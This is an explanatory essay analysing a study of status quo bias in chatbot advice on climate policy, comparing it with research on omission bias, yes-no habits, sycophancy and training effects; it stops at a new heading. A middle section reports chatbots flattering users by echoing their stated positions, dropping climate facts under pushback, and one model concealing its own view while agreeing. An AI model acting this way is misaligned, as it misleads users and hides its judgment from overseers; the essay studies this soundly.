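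The University of Waterloo says the findings were "most obvious in policymaking", but it lists recipes and home heating among the subjects tested without giving their results. A reader could easily assume that the chatbots showed the bias in all four subjects. The figure of nearly 55,000 prompts adds to this impression, though about 70% of them were about policy if the two newer models answered only policy questions. ScholarPeer's headline is just as general, but its subheading says that recipe and heating advice "showed no clear bias".

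The 28,800 prompts in the subheading of DeWeerdt's article, *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, all come from the policy experiment, where the user is someone like a political staffer, though the headline might make readers think of their own next car or furnace. The heating results are more relevant to someone choosing a furnace. About one heating suggestion in five was a heat pump, and the researchers did not see that as a strong sign of bias.

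## Experiments that test other explanations

In the turbine example, the chatbot's advice amounts to "no" under both framings. A preference for what already exists would produce these answers, but so would a habit of saying "no", a preference for inaction, or a tendency to endorse whatever the user has already decided.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If chatbots tend to say "no", a user can partly get around this by asking whether to keep a policy as well as whether to repeal it. Rewording the question would not help if chatbots favor the status quo.

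### A habit of saying "no"

A chatbot that ignores the plan and answers "no" to 68% of questions would have a proceed rate of 32% when a user asks whether to introduce a new plan. If the existing framing asks whether to repeal the plan, every "no" counts as advice to keep it, so the proceed rate would be 68%. Both figures are within two percentage points of the Waterloo results, although this chatbot gives no weight to whether a plan already exists.

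If the existing framing asks whether to keep the plan, the same habit produces no gap at all:

| Question in the existing framing | Proceed rate, new plans | Proceed rate, existing plans |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Should we repeal it?" | 32% | 68% |
| Always "Should we keep it?" | 32% | 32% |
| Half of each | 32% | 50% |
| Waterloo results | 34% | 70% |

With the "keep" wording, a habit of saying "no" would make a real bias look smaller, because it would lower a high proceed rate by more points than a low one. If a fifth of all answers were automatic "no"s, a true gap of 45 points would appear as 36.

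The two accounts of the study suggest different wordings of the questions. The question in ScholarPeer's turbine example is about repeal, but the University of Waterloo describes models answering "yes" when asked whether to proceed with plans already in place, which sounds more like a question about keeping them. ScholarPeer doesn't explain how the two phrasings of each dilemma differed or give separate results for them. If one phrasing was about repeal and the other about keeping, a habit of saying "no" could account for about half of the gap. Separate results would then be very informative, since the habit alone would produce a gap of 36 points for the repeal questions and none for the others.

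### Moral dilemmas asked both ways

Some LLMs lean toward answering "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models either advised someone on a decision or answered as if they were making it themselves.

In the first of four studies, a representative sample of 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the good of the group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models gave more altruistic answers to these than the people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow medically assisted suicide. The models usually endorsed doing nothing in these cases, and this bias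 toward inaction, called omission bias, was stronger in the models than in people. According to PsyPost, the models' answers favored inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

If "yes" always means acting, a "no" could come from omission bias or from a habit of saying "no". In a second study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues separated the two by rewording the dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example. A person is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether they leave the call to help, and the other asks whether they stay on it. Someone who prefers inaction answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the person must either leave or stay.

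Most of the models, unlike the people in the study, leaned toward "no", so their advice could change with the wording. GPT-4o was the exception in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper.

The third study gave 491 people and four models everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The models again showed both biases. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

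If these figures are the share of "no" answers minus the share of "yes" answers, the model with the largest gap answered "no" about 67% of the time, and the model with the smallest about 55%. Under the repeal wording, this habit of answering "no" would produce gaps of about 34 and 10 points for these two models in the Waterloo experiment, even if they had no preference for existing plans. The Waterloo gap was 36 points, averaged over six chatbots. The habit could explain all of it only if it were slightly stronger in the average chatbot than in the most extreme of the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested. It could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

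The size of the habit in one set of questions also doesn't reliably predict its size in another. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that many models lean toward "yes" or "maybe" on questions about medical research, though newer models lean less toward "yes". A chatbot that often says "no" to questions about moral decisions may therefore often say "yes" to questions about medical findings. To reliably measure how often the Waterloo chatbots would say "no" out of habit, researchers would have to ask them the Waterloo questions in both wordings.

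### A preference for inaction

Omission bias fits the Waterloo results under either wording. In the turbine example, not adopting a new pause and keeping an existing one both require no action. An adviser who simply preferred inaction would oppose the new pause and support the existing one, however the staffer worded the question.

The bias seems large. 404 Media describes questions in which one option helps others, such as staying in a job that the person hates but that benefits many people. People chose the helpful option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

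Like the Waterloo comparison, this one measures how much more often a model supports an option when the option requires no action. The difference was about 49 points in the questions about helping and 36 points in the Waterloo dilemmas.

Some of what Cheung and colleagues measured could itself be status quo bias. Staying in a job requires no action, but it also continues an existing arrangement. The same is true of declining to legalise a practice, which PsyPost describes as "maintaining the status quo". In the roommate example, the person who stays on the call takes no new action and also continues what they were already doing. The rewording separates a habit of saying "no" from preferences for inaction and for the status quo, but it doesn't separate those two preferences from each other.

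The trolley problem comes closer to testing inaction by itself, because there is no policy or arrangement to preserve. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it toward one person instead. In the related footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports what happened when researchers asked two models for advice on both dilemmas, 1,000 times each:

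| Model | Advised pulling the lever | Advised against | Advised pushing the man | Advised against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 0% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

The remaining answers avoided a clear "yes" or "no", or refused to help. Refusals were most common in o1-mini's answers to the footbridge dilemma, where they made up a third of the total.

In both dilemmas, "yes" means acting, so a model with an overwhelming bias toward inaction would rarely answer "yes". GPT-4o's answers changed greatly with the kind of action, and o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, nearly always advised pulling the lever. This suggests that omission bias can disappear when the benefit of acting is clear. But the trolley problem is so famous that a model may have learned the usual answer from its training text, and that answer is unlikely to help with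 a question about turbines and migrating birds.

If newer models were generally more willing to recommend action, omission bias alone would predict a smaller Waterloo gap in them. But the two models from 2026 showed the same pattern as the original six. This slightly favours status quo bias as the explanation, although a difference between two older models on two famous dilemmas is weak evidence that newer models are generally more willing to recommend action.

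### Choices without a "no"

The economist John Horton put the 1988 safety budget question to GPT models simulating decision makers, who had to choose among several ways of dividing the money. His experiment shows that LLMs can favour an existing option even when "no" isn't one of the answers.

That result shows that such a pattern can arise without a habit of saying "no". A preference for inaction could still explain it, since keeping the current division also changes nothing.

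A simulated decision maker also differs from an adviser because it is supposed to answer as a person would. People have status quo bias, so the model succeeds if it chooses the existing option as often as they do. Its training text probably includes discussions of the 1988 experiments, and it could reproduce their result because it has learned how people choose, just as a psychologist can predict a bias without sharing it. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) treats such prediction as a task in its own right.

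A staffer who asks for advice on wind turbines does not want a prediction of what a typical person would do. The bias in the simulations is a reason to look for the same bias in advice, but only an experiment on advice can show that advice is biased too.

### Agreeing with a statement

A model might also tend to agree with whatever statement or proposal it is given. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann measured this tendency in discussions between two copies of the same model (*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, 2026). They tested six models on 12 topics, including climate change, abortion, free will, and whether pizza is better than sushi.

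The researchers first gave each copy an opinion, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The two copies then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked each copy how much it agreed with a statement such as "climate change is an important issue to address", and how much it agreed with the opposite statement.

Asking about both a statement and its opposite separates the model's view from its tendency to agree. Suppose a model answers +1.5 to the statement and +0.5 to its opposite. A consistent model's two answers would add up to zero. A simple estimate of this model's tendency to agree is half their sum, or +1, and an estimate of its view of the topic is half their difference, or +0.5. The same calculation would work for a policy question asked once about keeping a plan and once about repealing it.

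Brockers and colleagues used a more detailed statistical model to explain how opinions moved from one round to the next. Two of its parts are:

- movement toward the other copy = strength × (the other copy's opinion − own opinion)
- movement toward the model's default view = strength × (default view − own opinion)

The strengths decrease over the rounds. Other parts measure the tendency to agree, and also anchoring, a pull toward the first opinion in the discussion.

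The pull toward the default view, which Brockers and colleagues call topic bias, explained more of the movement in opinions than any other factor. On subjects with a scientific consensus, the default view was close to that consensus. Anchoring explained very little, and in five of the six models opinions tended to move slightly away from the first one expressed.

The tendency to agree was strong in Llama, moderate in two versions of Mixtral and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Qwen tended to disagree.

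None of this readily explains the Waterloo result. A default view of bird protection would raise or lower support for the pause in both framings, so it would not create a gap between them. A tendency to agree would make a chatbot say "yes" both to introducing a new plan and to repealing an old one, which is the reverse of what the study found. If the framing with an existing plan asked about keeping it, the same tendency would raise both proceed rates equally. The tendency could not create the gap in either case, and in the first case it would hide part of a real bias.

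The results show that a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" depends heavily on the question. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong bias toward "no" in the moral dilemmas, but a small version of the same model tended strongly to agree in the discussions. Model size may explain some of this contrast, and so may the difference between judging a statement and advising on a decision. The discussions mostly used small or older models, and none that reason at length before answering.

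### Agreeing with the user

Agreeing with a user is different from agreeing with a statement, because a chatbot can guess what the user wants from details the question doesn't ask about. The University of Waterloo describes its policy result this way, as chatbots reinforcing "decisions the user already made". If the staffer's government adopted the turbine pause, a chatbot that advises keeping it may be supporting the staffer's past decision rather than the pause itself, so sycophancy could produce the gap.

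Sycophancy could also narrow the gap. A staffer who asks whether to repeal a policy may sound as if they want to, and a sycophantic chatbot would encourage them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the chatbot gives more weight to the earlier decision or to the doubt in the question.

*Advising or Convincing?* measured how strongly a stated opinion affects what models say. Two judge models scored each answer from −4 to +4, where positive numbers meant support for the side the tested model had chosen when forced to pick. Each question produced a score for a user who leaned toward the model's side and another for a user who leaned the other way:

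- pull of the model's own position = (first score + second score) ÷ 2
- pull of the user's position = (first score − second score) ÷ 2

For example, if a model scored +3 with the user who agreed with it and −1 with the user who didn't, its own position had a pull of 1 and the user's had a pull of 2. The table gives averages for 50 public policy questions, where users said that someone had asked them the question and that they leaned one way.

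| Model | Pull of its own position | Pull of the user's position | Answers with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

In *Advising or Convincing?*, the user's position influenced Ministral almost five times as much as it influenced Muse. If agreement with the user were the main cause of the Waterloo gap, one might expect the gap to vary between chatbots to a similar extent. The University of Waterloo reports that the chatbots responded similarly, which counts against this explanation. However, the comparison is loose because the two studies tested different sets of models, and the users in *Advising or Convincing?* said which way they leaned, while the staffer in the turbine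 example only asks a question.

Across all subjects, the user's position shifted the models' answers about half a point less when users described the decision as their own and asked for help with it. The influence of the models' own positions stayed about the same. Asking for real advice therefore made the models less agreeable, which is another reason to doubt that agreement with the user explains all of the Waterloo result.

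The study also found that a model's advice does not always show which side it would choose if it had to pick one. Muse rarely reached a verdict when a user asked for help thinking a policy question through, but it took a strong side on 73% of the questions when forced to choose. Sonnet reached verdicts just as rarely, but took a strong side on only 4% when forced to choose. A chatbot's advice and its forced choices are therefore different measurements, and a bias could affect either one.

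The researchers examined the internal activity of three models for positions that the answers did not reveal. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from that activity, to detect whether a model agreed with the user. On policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline, even though Ministral's answers closely followed the user. Changing the activity in the direction the probe had found could reverse the advice. For Qwen, this change moved the average score from +1.29 to −1.76.

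The same method could show whether the word "existing" changes a chatbot's internal judgment or only its advice. If a probe found that the model favoured the turbine pause only when the pause was already in force, the framing would be changing the model's judgment. If the judgment stayed the same while the advice changed, the cause would more likely be a rule about what to tell people, such as being cautious about recommending change.

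Chatbots can also give in to users after answering correctly. UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users pushed back (BusinessGreen, *'Sycophantic by design'*, 2026). They warned of a "design flaw" in their report, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026).

Pushback can't explain the Waterloo gap, because the researchers counted one answer to each prompt and no user objected to it. But it affects how much the gap might matter in a longer conversation. If models drop an established fact when a user objects, they may drop a recommendation even more easily, since advice on a trade-off has no accepted right answer. A staffer who already wanted to repeal the pause might only need to say so to change the model's advice. The status quo bias would then mostly affect users who had no firm view and accepted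 the first answer.

### Fine-tuning as a possible source

Companies first train an LLM to predict text and then fine-tune it to answer as an assistant. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the version without fine-tuning had neither.

This comparison has a weakness, because a model without fine-tuning is not trained to answer questions. Its answers may be partly random, and random answers show no consistent bias. The study's third version, Centaur, had learned to answer such questions because researchers had fine-tuned it on data from psychology experiments, and it did not show the biases either. The biases therefore probably come from the kind of fine-tuning that makes a chatbot, rather than from fine-tuning in general. However, all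 three versions come from one family of models, and other companies may train their chatbots differently.

Maximilian Maier, one of the study's three authors, told PsyPost that the biases came from efforts to teach the model what the company and its users considered good behaviour. A common method is to have people rate a model's answers and train it to produce more of what they like. Maier argues that these ratings are not enough to detect the biases. One reason could be that each answer looks reasonable by itself, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares two answers. One person may find advice to keep the turbine pause sensible, and another may think the same of advice not to introduce it.

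Brockers and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of text can change a model's answers about climate change. They sorted climate messages from Telegram, a messaging platform, by opinion, then fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral, each on 725 messages expressing a different level of agreement. Each version's default answers moved toward the opinion in its messages. The version trained on strong disagreement rejected the statement that climate change is an important issue, which none of the other models did when the researchers assigned them that opinion through a prompt alone.

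Cheung and colleagues traced omission bias and the yes–no bias to fine-tuning, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on the Waterloo dilemmas. If the Waterloo bias also comes from fine-tuning, that would help explain why chatbots from different companies behaved alike, since companies tend to reward similar qualities, such as caution. It would also mean that the bias does not simply reflect outdated training text, as it might with electric cars, so newer text would do little to change it. Training on matched pairs of questions, with a reward for consistent advice, might reduce it.

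### A plan that expires unless someone renews it

A habit of saying "no" could explain a large part of the Waterloo gap if the existing framing always asked about repealing the plan, but none of it if that framing always asked about keeping the plan. Omission bias or a preference for existing plans could explain the whole gap in either case. So could a tendency to support the user's past decisions, though the similarity between chatbots makes this explanation less likely.

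Status quo bias and omission bias are hard to separate here because the two framings differ both in whether the plan already exists and in what happens if nobody acts. Without action, an existing plan normally continues and a new one doesn't start. Researchers faced the same problem in studying people long before LLMs. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in LLMs, cites Maurice Schweitzer's 1994 paper *Disentangling status quo and omission effects*.

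One extra condition would separate them in chatbots. Suppose the turbine pause is already in force but will expire at the end of the month unless the government renews it. Keeping the pause now requires action. Half of the prompts ask whether to renew it, and half ask whether to let it expire. Each explanation predicts a different pair of answers:

| Tendency | "Should we renew it?" | "Should we let it expire?" |
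|---|---|---|
| Preference for what exists | Yes | No |
| Preference for inaction | No | Yes |
| Habit of saying "no" | No | No |
| Agreement with whatever the question proposes | Yes | Yes |

Real chatbots would give a mixture of these answers and would also respond to the merits of the plan, so it is more useful to compare proceed rates. Averaging over the two questions cancels any general lean toward "yes" or "no". If a preference for existing plans caused the whole Waterloo gap, expiring plans should have a proceed rate of about 70%, like other existing plans. If omission bias caused the whole gap, their rate should be about 34%, like new plans. A rate halfway between would suggest that both contribute equally.

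A second check would use a new plan that takes effect automatically unless the government stops it. Here the predictions are reversed, as status quo bias predicts a proceed rate of about 34% and omission bias predicts about 70%. Adding both conditions to the 24 scenarios would double the policy prompts per chatbot from 4,800 to 9,600.

The prompts would need to give a neutral reason for the deadline, such as that all regulations from a certain year expire together. Otherwise, a chatbot might infer from the deadline that the government meant the policy to be temporary, which is a legitimate argument against renewal.

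A chatbot that tends to support the user's past decisions would also advise renewing the pause, so testing for that tendency requires a different experiment. The prompt could vary whether the staffer's own party adopted the pause or a rival party did so over the staffer's objections. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did something similar in their question about water, where a previous commissioner had made the earlier allocation. If the gap remained when the rival party had adopted the pause, the chatbots would not simply be supporting what the user had done.

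The difference between status quo bias and omission bias matters because some climate policies have end dates. Governments often subsidize heat pumps or electric cars for a fixed number of years and then decide whether to extend the subsidies. A chatbot that prefers existing policies would tend to recommend extending a subsidy, while one that prefers inaction would tend to recommend letting it lapse. The Waterloo results are compatible with either bias.

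## What chatbots say when asked open questions

The staffer in the turbine example asks the chatbot to judge a specific plan, but many questions are more open. When a person asks how to solve water scarcity, the chatbot chooses which solutions to mention, and the person may never consider the ones it leaves out.

Researchers study such answers through audits, in which they put a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and describe the answers. An audit can show what users are likely to read, what the answers omit and whether different companies' chatbots agree. It can't isolate a cause the way the Waterloo policy experiment did unless it uses matched pairs of questions. Calling the answers biased also requires something to compare them with, such as a survey, a market or an idea of what a good answer would contain, and anyone who rejects the comparison can reasonably reject the finding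 of bias.

### Nine environmental problems, 1,512 answers

In 2025, Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia published an audit, *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, in *Environmental Research Letters*. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), they wrote 14 prompts about the definition of environmental problems, the evidence for them, their causes and consequences, and possible solutions. Three researchers separately put every prompt to four chatbots about each of nine problems, including climate change, deforestation, water scarcity and plastic in the sea, and collected 1,512 answers in total.

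The team sorted the biases they saw in the answers using a list they had compiled from earlier studies. They also counted certain words. For questions about who was responsible for a problem, for example, they counted how often the answers mentioned governments and other groups.

Van der Ven writes in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that the chatbots avoided radical solutions and were far more likely to propose combinations of incremental ones, such as cleaner technology and public education. Nearly all the answers omitted the term "environmental justice", and the chatbots avoided suggesting that societies rethink endless economic growth. They blamed governments much more often than businesses or financial organizations. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones.

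"Incremental" describes the size of a change, not whether a plan is already in place. A new public education campaign would count as a new plan in the Waterloo policy experiment, so a chatbot that proposes one is recommending change. The audit is evidence that chatbots are cautious, but not that they favour existing plans, because a chatbot could propose only modest changes and still treat new and existing plans alike.

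Whether the answers were too cautious depends on how much change the problems require. Van der Ven argues that modest measures are far too slow to avert environmental crises, but an audit can't test that. The criticism of education is easier to check, and van der Ven told Anthropocene there was "overwhelming evidence" that public awareness doesn't work as a solution to problems like climate change. If so, the chatbots recommended something ineffective, whatever one thinks of radical policies.

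The coding has a weakness too, because a team that looks for a list of biases is more likely to notice those than others. Word counts can also mislead, because a sentence that calls on governments to restrain polluters adds to the count for governments even though it blames the polluters. The four chatbots (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2) are all more than three years old.

### Greener than the German public

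For the much newer audit *Greener Than Humans?*, researchers from the German Environment Agency and two other organizations gave 31 models questions from Germany's environmental awareness survey and compared their answers with those of the 2,552 people who had taken it in 2024.

Seven of the questions measure feelings about the environment, such as worry about what future generations will inherit. Ten measure beliefs, such as whether economic growth has natural limits. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10. Of the 31 models, 19 were above the German average on both scores, and only four were below it on both. The differences were modest, as 22 models were within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that the researchers say includes about 68% of Germans.

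The models also recommended greener behaviour. The researchers asked about heating, electricity, travel and food, then calculated how much CO2 a person would save by following each model's answers. The savings ranged from less than one tonne a year to about five. Models with greener beliefs generally gave advice that would save more.

The two audits used different tasks, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with van der Ven's results. In a survey, the model only has to rate its agreement with a statement, such as one about limits to growth, whereas an open question requires it to raise the idea itself. A model might agree that growth has limits and still not mention them when listing solutions.

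The scores also depend on who seems to be asking. For three of the models, the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed a professional role, such as chief financial officer or employee of an environmental group. They plotted each pair of scores as a point on a graph and measured how far the point moved. The average move was 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A move of 1.9 is equivalent to a change of about 1.4 points in each score, which is a lot when all the models' usual scores were between 6 and 10.

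The researchers also had users identify with one of five groups in the survey, from committed environmentalists to populist opponents of environmental policy. The models changed their answers but missed the groups' real positions by about two points on average. Users who mention their politics may therefore get different answers from those a model's usual score describes.

### Strong attitudes and cautious decisions

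A chatbot can express strong concern for the environment and still favour the existing option in a particular decision, because other things also affect its advice. Suppose a chatbot adds up points for each plan and recommends the plan if the total is above zero. It gives a plan to close a street to cars 6 points for the environment and subtracts 8 for inconvenience. Its status quo bias adds 4 points to any plan already in place. The closure scores −2 if it is new and +2 if it already exists, so the chatbot opposes introducing it but supports keeping it.

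A second chatbot has the same bias but gives the closure only 3 points for the environment. Its totals are −5 and −1, so it opposes the closure in both cases. In this example, only the greener chatbot's advice depends on the framing. Stronger environmental attitudes raise support for both new and existing green plans, but they don't remove the extra points for existing ones.

Environmental attitudes may not favour either side. In the turbine example, protecting birds and cutting emissions are both environmental goals, so a high score on the German survey doesn't show which matters more.

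*Greener Than Humans?* gives an example of models' attitudes not matching their decisions. The researchers asked models what emitting a tonne of CO2 should cost. Most answered between 50 and 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's estimate of 300 euros for the damage. Eleven answered 100 euros or less, roughly in the range of prices in the European Union's carbon market, where a permit cost an average of 73 euros in 2025. Most models also estimated that the economic cost of a tonne was at least as high as the price they thought it should have. The models' willingness to pay for environmental protection was only weakly related to their other answers.

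The low prices could reflect a preference for current policy, or the models may have encountered the market price more often than the damage estimate. The researchers are also wary of these answers because models handle large amounts of money poorly. When asked how much they would invest to preserve ecosystems, some gave answers that differed by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question used billions or trillions.

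Other researchers have found the same kind of gap with general values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about values and then made choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices reflected was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For people it was 0.41, so the inconsistency is not unique to LLMs. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial gaps in six models, and these gaps varied with the value, the culture and the topic. Surveying a chatbot's attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for testing its advice.

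### Investing $10,000

If chatbots generally favour the familiar, they should also do so outside environmental questions. Investment advice is a good test because the recommended portfolios can be compared with the whole market. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini advise people with $10,000 to invest. The investors were 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. Each chatbot produced ten portfolios for each of the nine combinations of age and risk tolerance, 270 in total.

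The researchers compared the portfolios with a fund that holds shares from around the world in proportion to their market value:

| Risk | Measure | Chatbots | World fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much in one country | Share invested in the United States | Over 93% | 59% |
| Too much in a few sectors | Sum of the squared sector shares | Higher | Lower |
| Chasing trends | Share in the three most heavily traded stocks of recent months | Up to 28% | 9% |
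| Trying to beat the market | Share in single stocks and actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |
| High costs | Average annual fees of the funds | Higher | Lower |

The sector measure rises as money becomes more concentrated. A portfolio split evenly among four sectors scores 0.25 (4 × 0.25²), while one with 70% in one sector and 10% in each of the others scores 0.52. The chatbots put about 5 percentage points more than the world fund into technology and 8 points more into consumer goods and services that people buy mainly in good times.

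The advice did vary with the investor's appetite for risk. The share in heavily traded stocks was as low as 0.7% for cautious investors and up to 38% for those willing to take a lot of risk. Asking to avoid management fees was less effective, as over 48% of the money still went into single stocks and actively managed funds. Winder and colleagues later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same risks, with even more concentration in a few sectors.

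The concentration did not clearly hurt the investors during the following 18 months. After adjusting for how much the portfolios fluctuated, returns from ChatGPT's and Gemini's advice did not differ significantly from the world fund's, while Copilot's were worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the better results to a boom in technology shares; the same concentration would have been costly in a slump.

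The comparison may exaggerate how strongly chatbots favor American companies. The question is in English, gives the amount in dollars and asks for ticker symbols, so a chatbot could reasonably guess that the user is American. Investors commonly hold a larger proportion of shares from their own country than a world fund does. Asking the question in euros, as a user in Germany, would help show whether the chatbots favor American companies in general or because they guess that the user is American.

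More importantly, this isn't a test of status quo bias, because the user has cash and no existing investments, as in the neutral version of the inheritance question. The results show that chatbots favour well-known companies, but not that they would advise someone who already owned a portfolio of Asian shares to keep it.

### A preference for something new

Chatbots also strongly recommend at least one relatively new option, artificial intelligence. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for the five best fields to study, industries to work in, sectors to invest in and ideas for a startup. The questions didn't mention AI. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, four commercial models included AI in 99% of their lists of fields to study and 70% of their lists of investments. In a revised version with 11 models, AI appeared in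 about three-quarters of all lists and nearly always ranked first when it did.

These lists don't prove a bias, since AI might be the best answer. The questions also ask for the "top" or "most promising" options at the moment, which makes AI more likely to appear. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore called the result "prominence" and used questions with known answers to look for bias.

The researchers asked the models to estimate salaries for jobs in US Department of Labor records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for other jobs in the same occupation, place and industry. They also overestimated the number of students completing AI degrees, compared with other computing degrees.

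In a further test, the researchers changed only the job title. An AI title raised the pay estimate by 10.2%. That was 7.3% more than the real difference in pay could justify, which implies a real difference of about 2.7%. This is much better evidence of bias than the lists are, because the other details stayed the same. The test resembles the Waterloo policy experiment, which varied the framing instead of a job title. However, the researchers had to replace whole titles, so a word other than "AI" might account for part of the effect.

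A chatbot with a general preference for long-established options would recommend medicine or law more often than AI, so the result is evidence against the idea that chatbots resist everything new. It doesn't contradict the Waterloo policy result, because a user who asks what to study hasn't said they are already studying something. The same chatbot might put AI first on its list and still tell a contented history student not to switch.

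### Does frequency in training text explain both?

People write a great deal about American technology companies and AI. If LLMs recommend what appears most often in their training text, that could explain both results without any preference for the status quo. It could also explain why chatbots propose familiar environmental measures and, if much of their text is old, why they recommend too few electric cars. Winder and colleagues suggest that English-language text and media coverage draw chatbots toward American shares. Trabelsi and colleagues list enthusiasm about AI in the training text among several possible causes, but neither team measured that text.

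In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. This let them count how often the text mentioned each of 2,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They then had two models judge which item in each of many pairs was more popular, and turned the judgments into a ranking.

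The larger model's popularity ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the items appeared in the training text. Among the items that appeared least, that correlation was only 0.31, but the ranking's correlation with visits to the items' Wikipedia pages was much lower, at 0.10. Frequency in the training text therefore seems to strongly influence how a model ranks popularity.

However, models don't always recommend what they judge to be popular. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. When asked simply to name a brand of running shoe, the models most often named Nike. When they recommended some brands and then picked one, they most often picked Brooks. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from a market leader to a smaller or more specialized brand. For electric cars, it changed from Tesla to Hyundai.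 Each model picked the brand it had originally named only 31% of the time.

Parikh also tested OLMo models from the family Mozafari and colleagues had studied, and a similar model called Tulu. Before any fine-tuning, Tulu usually completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox, but most often completed one about a well-known browser with Chrome. This suggests that a model's recommendations depend on how often something is recommended in its training text, rather than how often it is mentioned.

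Fine-tuning then strengthened the preference. The chance of picking the recommended brand over the famous one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage in which models learn which of two answers is better. The training examples contained almost no brands. Parikh found only three pairs of answers, out of 260,000 for OLMo, in which the better answer named the recommended brand. The models seem to have learned a general preference and applied it to brands, though Parikh doesn't know exactly how.

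Two other studies of brands also suggest that fame has a limited effect. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models often left out large, established brands and sometimes favoured expensive ones, as with cordless drills. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), well-known brands won almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but any difference in quality removed their advantage. Fame may therefore matter most when the user gives the chatbot little other information, as in a short question about where to invest.

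How often training text recommends or praises something still explains the two results better than a preference for the status quo. Neither the investor nor the student in these questions has an existing choice to keep. If "status quo" just means whatever is familiar, it explains the choice of American shares but not the enthusiasm for AI. Frequent praise for American shares and AI would explain both results, although nobody has yet measured how common that praise is, and fine-tuning probably contributes too.

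Frequency in the training text explains the Waterloo policy result much less well. Both framings describe the same trade-off, so the amount of training text about it is the same for each. Something about a plan being in place must change the advice.

Training text could still be responsible, if it taught the models that people prefer to keep what they have. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value and said that people preferred one of them. Both models then favoured a fixed payment in that currency over a lottery, though less strongly when the payment was smaller. They showed this preference even when the reported choices revealed nothing about which currency people liked, such as a choice of 12 units of one over 11 of the other.

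The researchers also gave the models scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed, even though the papers described it as a bias. Published research on status quo bias could affect models in a similar way.

However, the models in these experiments had the information in the prompt, which may influence them more than information in their training text. Cheung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 had no omission bias without fine-tuning. This also counts against the explanation, because that version had learned from the same original text as the chatbot.

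## What chatbot advice does to people's decisions

Wynes, Shah and Milardović measured what chatbots say but not what people do afterwards. According to the headline of DeWeerdt's article, chatbots "may be talking people out of climate action". That would happen only if people asked for such advice, followed it, and made a different choice than they would have made without it.

The effect of status quo bias depends on how many people would have made the same choice after different advice. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 of a million car buyers ask a chatbot which car to get. For 10,000 of them, the bias changes the advice from an electric car to a petrol car, and 75% of these buy a petrol car. If 60% would have done so even after advice to go electric, the bias prevented 1,500 electric car sales. If each electric car saves two tonnes of CO2 a year, the bias adds 3,000 tonnes a year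 to emissions. Counting all 7,500 petrol car sales as caused by the bias would give 15,000 tonnes.

### How many people ask

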